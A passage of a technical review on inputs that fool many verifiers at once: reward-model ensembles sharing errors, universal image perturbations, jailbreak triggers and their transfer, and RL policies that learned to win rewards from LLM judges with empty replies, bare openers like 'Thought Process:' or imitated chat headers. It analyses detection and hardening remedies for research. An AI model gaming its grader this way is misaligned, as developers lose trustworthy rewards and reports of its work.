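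Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one was used to pick the best of many responses, the models that shared its pretraining scored the chosen responses higher than the others did, evidently because they shared some of its errors.

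Ensembles therefore worked better when their members had different pretraining. When the largest of these reward models selected summaries, an evaluator preferred the selected summary to the original policy's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members did not.

Even the more varied ensembles had flaws that every member shared. About 8% of the responses in the training data for a helpful assistant were lists, but a policy trained against the ensemble wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. This fits the earlier account of a(y), the part of a reward that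 doesn't depend on the prompt, since five models trained on the same preferences can all learn to reward the same superficial feature.

The choice of evaluator can also hide a shared flaw. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences detected less exploitation than PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences.

The same wrong answers may pass several verifiers even when the verifiers come from different model families. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy on school arithmetic using four evaluators from different families, one of which was the policy itself. Each evaluator estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. This rule favours answers that no evaluator rates very low, so an answer rated 70% by all four earns more than one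 rated 99% by three and 1% by the fourth. Accuracy first rose, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly although the solutions were wrong.

In a separate run with the policy as the only evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts. This largely prevented the collapse and was more effective than using three additional models.

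### One perturbation for many image-text models

A shared component can carry a flaw into systems that otherwise have little in common. Many models that describe pictures or answer questions about them contain a CLIP image encoder, which is trained together with a text encoder to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings.

*X-Transfer Attacks* searches for one perturbation that moves the embeddings of pictures as far as possible from their original positions in many CLIP encoders at once. The search drew on a pool of up to 64 encoders and concentrated on those that the current perturbation fooled least. The perturbation could change each colour value by at most 12 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with 10 in the earlier experiments on classifiers.

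The study then tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool and on eight image collections, including traffic signs, cars and food. On average, a perturbation made on one encoder removed 48.4% of a model's normal accuracy, one made on a pool of 16 removed 69.2%, and one made on the pool of 64 removed 75.6%. Changing the pictures used in the search made little difference, so the variety of encoders mattered more than the variety of pictures.

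The same perturbation also worked on four models that combine an image encoder with a language model. Their captioning scores on one standard image collection fell by 29% to 64%, and their accuracy on one set of questions about pictures fell by 18% to 54%. On another set of questions, MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4%.

The search never used a language model, so the effect plausibly comes from the CLIP-type encoder. The language model receives only the encoder's output and can do little to recover what the encoder has lost. The encoders inside the four models were not in the pool either, so similar training must have been enough for the flaw to carry over, even without identical weights. But all four models have a CLIP-type encoder, and testing a model with a different kind would show how much of the effect depends on CLIP.

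### A shared weakness in Go programs

Very strong programs can share a weakness too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it is weak enough that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a threat that KataGo does not detect until it is too late.

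The strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs without any further training, and human experts learned to use it against several of them. KataGo chooses its moves using a network that estimates the chance of winning from each position, and this network works like a learned verifier that gives losing positions high scores. The strategy is not a universal input in the strict sense, because the opponent responds to each move.

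The weakness is also hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), an adversary given more training beat a defended program with a slight variant of its old strategy. The extra training took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and self-play games may rarely contain such rings. If other programs learned the same way, they would have the same gap in their training data. The transfer alone doesn't show that this gap is the cause, since the programs may have more in common than their training method.

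### Text triggers that did not transfer

Some inputs claimed to be universal have turned out to work on few other models. A text trigger is a string that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make a language model answer instead of refusing. The model is in effect a verifier of requests, and the trigger makes it accept one it should reject. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that triggers developed on open models also worked on others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

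Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the resulting triggers on 13 open models. The triggers worked on some, but on three (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β) they caused no additional harmful answers on average. Triggers did not transfer reliably in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of the Llama 2 chat model. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

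Triggers made for the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. A trigger that barely works on its own model is unlikely to work on another, so these failures are better evidence of how robust the model was, or how weak the search was, than of whether two models share flaws.

Robustness depended strongly on the type of safety training. The resistant models had learned from preferences between responses, while the vulnerable ones had only learned to imitate good responses. This difference barely showed in ordinary tests without a trigger, where the imitation-trained Saferpaca-7B gave harmful answers to 2.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling-7B-β. On the vulnerable models, most triggers also worked for new kinds of harmful request, so they were universal across requests even where they failed to transfer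 between models.

### What predicts transfer

For small changes to a picture, transfer has a simple geometric condition. Let v be a perturbation that follows the direction in which model A's loss rises fastest, and let g be the corresponding direction and steepness (the gradient) for model B. Then B's loss changes by approximately

‖v‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between v and g. The perturbation transfers if B is sensitive and the two directions are aligned, two of the conditions that Cox and Bunzel list in their summary of earlier work. The alignment doesn't have to be close. In 150,000 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.1 makes the effect roughly 39 times as large.

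Perturbations seem to transfer better between models with similar architectures. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used the convolutional network ResNet-50 to make perturbations for individual pictures, then tested them on seven other networks. Perturbations made with a standard method fooled three convolutional networks on an average of 50% of pictures and four vision transformers on 23%. One of the best methods raised these averages to 83% and 63%, so a different architecture gives less protection against a better attack. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, perturbations made on convolutional encoders worked poorly on transformers, but those made on transformers could carry over to convolutional encoders.

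For reward models, a shared base model is a good predictor that the same input will pass, as the experiment with pretraining seeds shows. Models with the same brand name can have entirely different weights, as the two Llama 2 chat models do because of their different sizes, so the name is a poor predictor. Among Hossain and colleagues' judges, models of the same family had less correlated errors than unrelated models on one dataset and more correlated errors on another.

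Training data can matter even when the base models differ. Reward models with different pretraining all favoured lists after learning from the same preferences. *X-Transfer Attacks* found that perturbations made on encoders trained with satellite and aerial images looked like such images. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported that triggers transferred between language-processing models, but acknowledged that the models had all learned from the same dataset. Master faces transferred much less often when both the architecture and the training data differed.

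The evidence on output format is mixed. Strings that imitate chat markers or a verdict can work on more than one judge because the judges read similar formats. For ordinary errors, format made no measurable difference in Hossain and colleagues' main test. Some judges compared two responses directly and others rated each response first, and errors were as correlated between judges using different formats as between judges using the same one.

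A shared training objective is the hardest factor to isolate. The Go programs and the CLIP encoders suggest that it matters, but models with the same objective usually have similar data and architectures too. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning to improve their judgements, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This kind of training therefore doesn't by itself explain why the errors of frontier judges are so strongly correlated.

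Researchers could separate these factors by training verifiers that differ in one respect at a time, searching for universal inputs on each and testing those inputs on all the others. Eisenstein and colleagues have published the 15 models they pretrained, five at each of three sizes. Fine-tuning these models on the same or different preference data would produce reward models that share pretraining, preference data, both or neither.

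## What happens when a model is trained or selected against a verifier that accepts too much?

A universal input can do harm without an attacker. If a policy happens to write a string that the verifier wrongly accepts, reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write that string again, just as it would with a correct solution.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues came across master keys this way when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The smaller model wrote four responses to each question and could use up to 1,024 tokens for each, but during training its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When given 5,000 other questions, it answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

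As the responses shrank, the policy moved rapidly away from the model it had started as. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the trained policy and π0 the starting model, the divergence for a question x is

D = average over responses y from π of log[π(y given x) / π0(y given x)].

For example, if the starting model gives a bare opener as its whole response once in 10,000 times and the trained policy always does, D is log 10,000, or about 9.2.

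The run penalised this divergence only weakly. When training maximises the average reward minus β × D, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.01. With rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of an accepted response relative to a rejected one would grow by a factor of e^100, so the penalty could do little to keep the policy close to its starting point.

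### Why one trick for every question is easy to learn

The same formula implies that the relative probabilities of two accepted responses to a question stay the same. An ideal policy would therefore not replace correct solutions with "Thought Process:". Real policies probably do so because one set of parameters produces the responses to all questions, so a change that increases the reward on one question also affects responses to the others.

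The run went through its questions once, so a trick that worked for a single question could earn at most four rewards, whereas a bare opener could earn rewards on every question. If the starting model wrote a bare opener in one of every 1,000 responses, about 120 would appear in the run even if training didn't make them more common. Bare openers are also simple to learn because solutions often begin with such a phrase, so the policy only has to stop early and can ignore the question.

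The trick also has to pay better than honest work. A policy that always writes the string w earns an average reward equal to the string's acceptance rate, AR(w). A policy that solves a share s of the questions earns

s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates on its attempts. With an acceptance rate of 90% for the opener, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, honest attempts earn more only if the policy solves over 94% of the questions.

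### How often does training collapse?

Li and colleagues repeated such training many times, with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy and Qwen3-30B as the judge. They used two versions of the judge, the original and one they had fine-tuned to reject strings from their search, and made ten runs with each version on each of two question sets. Each run had 500 steps with 16 outputs per step, or 8,000 outputs in total. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 outputs.

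| Result | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Accepted outputs that were correct (average of runs) | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Runs that ended with very short outputs | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

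The collapse threshold of 200 false positives is only 2.5% of the 8,000 outputs, so collapsed runs can differ widely. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had 275 and 236 false positives, and about 80% of the outputs the judge accepted were still correct. In the third, the judge wrongly accepted 5,629 outputs, and only 7.3% of all the outputs it accepted were correct. That run produced over 40% of all the false positives with the original judge. The medians are therefore a better guide than the means, and they show that hardening also helped in ordinary runs.

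Empty responses made up 88% of the original judge's false positives. The policies also learned to output text that imitates a chat format, including more than 200 outputs on GSM8K similar to "You are a helpful assistant".

The policy sometimes degenerated even with the hardened judge. Three of that judge's 20 runs ended with very short outputs, compared with six of 20 for the original judge, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one of the three, the policy ended up writing nothing even though the judge had wrongly accepted only 68 outputs in the whole run, so false rewards can't be the only cause of the degeneration.

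One run on MATH with the original judge supports the same conclusion. The policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps, then gibberish, and then empty responses from step 169 onwards. If it kept writing empty responses until the end of the run, it wrote about 5,300 of them, and the judge accepted 200 (4%). The judge would probably have accepted real attempts more often.

The training method may explain why such a policy doesn't recover. Li and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Four empty responses to one question all get the same reward, so none is above average and the policy learns nothing from them. A policy could start giving empty responses because of unstable training or a few false rewards and then be unable to stop.

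### Larger policies and other judges

A stronger policy should gain less from cheating because its honest answers score higher. In three runs on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge wrongly accepted 96, 164 and 191 outputs, and 85% of the accepted outputs were correct. None of the runs collapsed, but the typical number of false positives was about the same as for the small policy. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing, all three would avoid collapse 12.5% of the time, so these runs are weak evidence that larger policies are safer.

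Tests with fixed strings can be a poor guide to training. The strings from Li and colleagues' search covered 99% of MATH questions for Omni-Judge, but the small policy never discovered them, and its training did not collapse. The strings covered none of the MATH questions for General-Verifier, yet all five runs with that judge collapsed, and about half of the outputs were false positives. These runs collapsed because the judge tended to make up missing answers in its written reasoning, which the test with fixed strings could not detect.

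### How many accepted answers are correct?

A verifier that accepts too much also causes problems when developers don't use its verdicts as a training reward. They often generate many answers and keep those that a verifier accepts, either to give one to a user or to train another model on them.

Let b be the base rate, the share of generated answers that are correct. The verifier accepts a share b × TPR of all answers rightly and a share (1 − b) × FPR wrongly. The precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore

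precision = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR].

If 1% of a model's 10,000 answers to a hard problem are correct, a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% accepts 90 of the 100 correct answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 15.4% of the 585 accepted answers are correct. With the same verifier, this precision is 95% when half of the model's answers are correct and 67% when a tenth are, but less than 2% when one in 1,000 is.

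The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds before checking multiplied by TPR/FPR. Here the verifier multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by 18. A precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the verifier would have to multiply the original odds by 891, which requires an FPR of about 0.1%.

Training a policy against a verifier can raise the verifier's false positive rate. A verifier that accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers may accept 90% of the policy's wrong answers once the policy has learned a master key. The base rate of correct answers falls at the same time, because the policy has stopped solving the problems.

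### Why drawing more answers reaches a ceiling

A common way to use a verifier is to draw answers until it accepts one. In the example, each draw has a 0.9% chance of producing an accepted correct answer and a 4.95% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If the draws are independent, the chance that the first accepted answer is correct is 0.9/5.85, or 15.4%, no matter how many draws came before it. More draws only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something:

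| Draws allowed | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 15.3% | 84.4% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 15.4% | 84.6% | 0% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their verifier was the small set of tests that comes with each problem, rather than a learned model, and they used a much larger set to determine which accepted programs really worked. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The difference came largely from problems with poor tests.

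If a wrong answer does harm, the best number of draws can be very small. In an example with the same verifier as before, half of the problems are easy, with 80% of draws correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. With one draw per problem, 92% of the accepted answers are correct. With unlimited draws, only 57% are, because by then the verifier has accepted an answer to every hard problem too. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, three draws per problem are best.

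Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of draws was at most five for each of four Llama models. At higher penalties, it could be better not to use a weak model at all. For some models, the best number was much higher when the penalty was low, and they could not explain why the models differed so much.

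### Optimising against a score

When a reward model gives scores instead of verdicts, too much selection can make the results worse as well as waste effort. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before most of the work on master keys. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on preference labels from that model, then optimised language models against the proxies. True quality rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

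Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in true quality R:

- picking the best of n responses: R = d(α − β × d);
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β × log d).

Here α measures the initial gain and β how quickly further optimisation reduces it. For the best of n responses, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better results, but a larger policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. Penalising divergence affected true quality in the same way as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

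Random noise in the proxy would not produce such a fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality. If the two have equal variance, expected quality rises by half as much as the score. The fall therefore requires a different kind of error, such as very high scores for poor outputs. A universal input would cause this kind of error, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether such inputs caused the fall.

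Overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's comparisons used as a proxy for true quality.

More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

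σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the best of N normal variables exceeds their average by roughly σ√(2 log N).

Because of the logarithm, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 21% when p = 1. Experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true quality fitted the law closely. But the simplified model doesn't describe inputs that score highly on every prompt, so it can't predict how much damage they do once a policy finds them.

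### Detecting exploitation from inside the reward model

Developers can't see true quality during training, so they need other signs that a policy is exploiting the verifier. Responses that exploit a reward model can lie unusually far from ordinary ones in the reward model's internal representations, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses this distance as a warning sign.

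The method first computes the representations of responses from the model before reinforcement learning, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response with representation s is

D_M² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

In one dimension, D_M is the number of standard deviations between s and the mean. If ordinary representations are normally distributed, D_M² follows a known distribution, and the method flags a response if fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would be at least that far from the mean. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of responses flagged. Developers can track this share during training and stop when it rises.

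A single flag is weak evidence of exploitation, for the same reason that precision is low on hard problems. If 1% of responses exploit the reward model and the method flags all of them along with 1% of the rest, about half of the flags are false alarms. A rise in the share of responses flagged from 1% to 10% would be much clearer evidence.

The distance separated exploiting responses from ordinary ones for four language models on 15 datasets. However, GPT-4 had identified the exploiting responses by looking for common patterns of exploitation, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar patterns. The separation also appeared only in a reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, not in a standard one. Developers would have to train such a model to use the method.

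Simpler signs are enough to detect crude exploits. Checking response lengths or counting identical responses would have revealed the collapse in Zhao and colleagues' run. The rare false positives that remained in Li and colleagues' runs with the hardened judge are harder to spot, because they include coherent mathematical arguments that reach a wrong answer.

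## What narrows the set of accepted inputs, and how well does it work?

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it, their training runs stopped collapsing. Many other remedies add counterexamples to a verifier's training data, and nearly all work well against the kind of input they were designed to stop. Fewer studies have tested a remedy against inputs found afterwards, and their results are much more mixed.

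### Random noise in biometric training

The random vectors that Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar added to their training data as examples of strangers were not uniform. They drew each feature from a beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. If the user's average μ on a feature is below 0.5, the distribution has the parameters

α = 1 − μ and β = 0.5,

and if μ is above 0.5 they used the mirror image. Most draws fall near the two ends of the range, with more at the end away from the user. With μ = 0.2, for example, the average draw is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. The user's samples, other people's samples and the noise each made up a third of the training data.

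Each cell of the table gives the volume that the average classifier accepted before and after they added the noise.

| System | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.00 |
| Touch | 0.49 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.00 |
| Face | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.04 |
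| Voice | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.02 |

The volume was below the false positive rate in seven of the 16 systems before the change and in 14 after it. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 15, but its results show two exceptions, the linear SVMs for faces and voices.) The change had little effect on error rates, which stayed the same in ten systems, fell in three and rose in three. The largest rise was in the neural network for swipes, from 32.5% to 37.5%. Because these are equal error rates, the system also rejected 37.5% of its owners' own swipes.

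As with random images, the noise gave much less protection against random swipe recordings. The linear SVM for swipes accepted 45% of them without the noise and 44% with it. Once the training data also included features from random recordings or images, none of the eight swipe and face systems accepted more than 3% of such inputs. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar did not search for the input with the highest acceptance rate, so these tests don't show whether an input like a master face would still pass.

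### Making the acceptance region small by design

Adding noise shrinks an acceptance region indirectly. Wang and Qiao (2022), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, made the size of the region the quantity that training minimises. For each class k, their method looks for the region that solves

minimise P over unlabelled inputs x of V(k, x) = 1,

subject to P over inputs x of class k of V(k, x) = 0 being at most γ.

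With γ = 5%, the method looks for the region that contains 95% of the class and as few other inputs as possible. The unlabelled inputs come from the setting where the classifier will be used, and may include kinds of input absent from the training data. An input outside every region counts as an anomaly.

The method accepts x if f(x) is at least zero, where

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) − Σ βⱼ K(x, zⱼ) − ρ.

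Here the xᵢ are examples of the class, the zⱼ are unlabelled inputs, and K measures similarity. With a Gaussian K, similarity falls to zero as x moves away from all the data, so f(x) approaches −ρ. If ρ is positive, the classifier rejects all inputs far enough from the data, whereas a plain ReLU network can become more confident there. Training therefore favours a large ρ.

The drawback is that the classifier may reject a share γ of correct inputs. The guarantees that Wang and Qiao prove are for averages over the distribution of inputs, so they don't limit the acceptance rate of the worst input. Rejecting distant inputs also wouldn't stop a master face, which succeeds because it lies close to many people's embeddings.

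### Opening sentences labelled NO

The best-known counterexamples for LLM judges are the 20,000 opening sentences that Zhao and colleagues used to train their Master-RMs. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, such as one saying that we need to find two sets and their intersection.

Multi-sub RM is a good control for Master-RM-7B because it was trained on the same 160,000 ordinary answers but without these sentences. The table compares the two judges on the ten master keys, on ordinary answers and on the pool of strings that Li and colleagues found later. For that pool, it gives the share of questions on which at least one string passed.

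| Test | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten master keys, average | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten master keys, worst case | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| New strings, AIME | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| New strings, MATH | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| New strings, GSM8K | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| New strings, Multi-subject | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 82.5% | 84.4% |

The added sentences barely reduced ordinary accuracy and greatly reduced acceptance of the ten keys, but they made hardly any difference against the new strings. Both judges reject most of the new strings, but Master-RM-7B does only slightly better than its control, so the added sentences can't be the main reason.

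The 160,000 ordinary answers are a more likely reason. Qwen2.5-72B graded them, even though it is one of the judges that accept master keys most often. The judges trained on its verdicts did not develop this weakness, presumably because few of the answers were empty enough to trigger it.

It is hard to tell how serious the remaining 2% to 10% is. These figures describe a whole pool of strings without a control pool, and neither judge accepted any of the strings when they followed a wrong answer. But the strings came from searches on other models, which can miss a judge's own weaknesses. On General-Verifier, strings found this way passed for at most 3.8% of the questions in any set, while a text that imitated a chat format passed for 32% of the MATH questions. The opening sentences are also only one part of a solution, and Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases typical of the end, such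 as those announcing a check of the result, might need similar treatment.

### Training a judge on strings from a search

Li and colleagues used the strings from their search as counterexamples. For each judge they built 10,000 training examples, half labelled YES and half NO. The YES examples were reference answers with some untidy text in front. The NO examples were the strings alone, the strings placed inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged.

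Fine-tuning the Qwen3-30B judge reduced the share of questions covered by a pool of strings found on other model families from 98.3% to 0.4%. The judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers.

Omni-Judge was more difficult. It is built on a Llama model, so Li and colleagues trained it on 265 strings found on Llama models and tested it on 572 strings found on other families. The table shows the results for different selections from the 265 strings and for Zhao and colleagues' ten keys. The third column gives coverage of the 265 strings, the fourth gives coverage of the 572 new ones, and the last gives the share of correct answers accepted.

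| Strings used in training | Number | Coverage, 265 strings | Coverage, new strings | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% | 30.4% | at least 98.5% |
| Whole pool, sampled as found | 265 | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Whole pool, nine classes balanced | 265 | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| One from each of five classes | 5 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| Selection from nine classes | 10 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 100% |
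| Selection from nine classes | 20 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Selection from nine classes | 50 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| The ten most successful | 10 | 1.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues' ten keys | 10 | 0.5% | 15.0% | 100% |

Every version of the judge almost always rejects the 265 strings, including the version trained only on Zhao and colleagues' keys. A test on those strings therefore couldn't distinguish good versions from bad ones, even though their results on new strings range from 1.3% to 99.9%.

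Training on the original pool of strings did not help against new strings, because the pool was unbalanced. Li and colleagues sorted its 265 strings into nine classes by form. Short ordinary text accounted for 130 of them, and imitations of one kind of chat header for another 100. Only two imitated a heading such as "Reference Answer", but strings of this kind caused 99% of the remaining errors on the multi-subject questions. Balancing the nine classes raised that class's share of the training strings from less than a hundredth to a ninth, and the coverage of new strings fell to 10.0%.

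Two of the selections left the judge far more vulnerable than it had been without any training. The same happened when Li and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to define the classes, with coverage reaching 96% to 99%. They attribute the failure with 50 strings to the selection, because 41 of the 50 came from two classes. Perhaps the judge learned to reject only text that looked like those classes and became more willing to accept everything else. The judge accepted 100% of correct answers in both cases, so that measure does not reveal the problem.

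Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the differences between 4.0%, 10.0% and 15.0% may be partly due to chance. The good result for ten strings is also the best of several tries on the same test, so it probably looks better than it is. On Multi-sub RM, the number of strings made little difference, and the pool of new strings covered 0.5% to 1.0% of questions in every case.

Some of these results also held against later searches. A second round on two other models produced 3,954 more strings, which covered 12.3% of questions for the balanced version of Omni-Judge and 31% for the version trained on the pool as found. Li and colleagues then ran the search on the hardened judges themselves, and it changed no verdicts in 50 cases on Omni-Judge or in 807 on Qwen3-30B. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence, because the same search had found no universal strings on that judge before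 it was hardened. The Qwen3-30B result is stronger, because the original model had accepted strings from its own search on every question. But both searches were limited to short, natural strings, so a judge that resists them may still accept odder text from an attacker.

### Training image classifiers on perturbations

Image classifiers have proved harder to repair with counterexamples than Qwen3-30B was. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F and trained it further on its original pictures, adding one of the ten to each picture with probability one half. After five passes through the data, they computed a new perturbation, which fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the procedure, the next perturbation fooled the network on 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement.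 The retrained network also made slightly more mistakes on normal pictures.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to weaken the mechanism instead of training on particular perturbations. They observed that a universal perturbation concentrates the activity of a network's late layers on a few neurons. They measured this by the entropy

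H = −Σ p(k) log p(k),

where p(k) is the share of neuron k in the layer's activity after rescaling. If 1,000 neurons have equal shares, H is about 6.9, and if one neuron has everything, H is 0.

One method takes a normal picture and searches for a small change that minimizes the entropy. It then trains the network to label both the original and the changed picture correctly, so that the network has to rely on many features. The method needs at most 5% of the original training pictures and took an average of 19 minutes per network.

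Sun and colleagues tested it on perturbations that push pictures towards a label the attacker chose. They compared it with fine-tuning on ten known perturbations and with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training that generates new attacks on individual pictures throughout training. The table gives averages over six networks.

| Remedy | Perturbed pictures given the attacker's label | Perturbed pictures labelled correctly | Change in accuracy on normal pictures |
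|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 12.1% | none |
| Ten known perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | none |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| Democratic training | 2.6% | 66.5% | −2.2 points |

TRADES protects the labels best but lowers normal accuracy by 11 points. DensePure, which removes noise from each picture and classifies several cleaned copies, lowered it by 12.1 points. Democratic training protects the labels somewhat less but keeps most of the normal accuracy.

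But these perturbations were not made for the repaired networks. When Sun and colleagues computed new ones with the same method, the repaired networks gave the attacker's label to 23.6% of pictures on average, about nine times as often as with the old perturbations. The rate ranged from 5.8% on GoogLeNet to 40.9% on ShuffleNetV2. It also depended on the search method, with three methods achieving 11.5%, 16.5% and 1.1% on ResNet-50.

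The 23.6% is not directly comparable with the 76.2% for fine-tuning in 2016, because Sun and colleagues counted only pictures that received the attacker's label, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label, which is much easier to cause. For perturbations without a chosen label, democratic training lowered the fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, though the rate was still 55.9% on VGG-19. Sun and colleagues did not repeat this test with new perturbations made for the repaired networks.

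Another of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation but not the remedy. They made perturbations for ResNet-50 that kept the entropy close to its normal value of 7.1. The network still gave 75.9% of the perturbed pictures the attacker's label, about as many as with ordinary perturbations. So universal perturbations often lower entropy but don't have to. The repaired network resisted these perturbations too, so the training must do something more general than prevent the drop in entropy.

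### Reward models

The same idea applies to reward models that give scores. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bukharin and colleagues on adversarial training, in which a reward model is trained on counterexamples made from responses it overrates.

Other methods change what the reward model relies on. Lu and colleagues' method favours responses that reflect their prompt, and they tested it with rewritten answers. A standard reward model with nine billion parameters did no better than chance at scoring an answer above an equally long version that drifted off topic. With their method, it scored the on-topic answer higher in 64.2% of cases. Length also had almost no effect on which version scored higher when both had the same content. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.7% for ordinary chat and from 89.7% to 88.2% for safety, where a refusal can look off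 topic.

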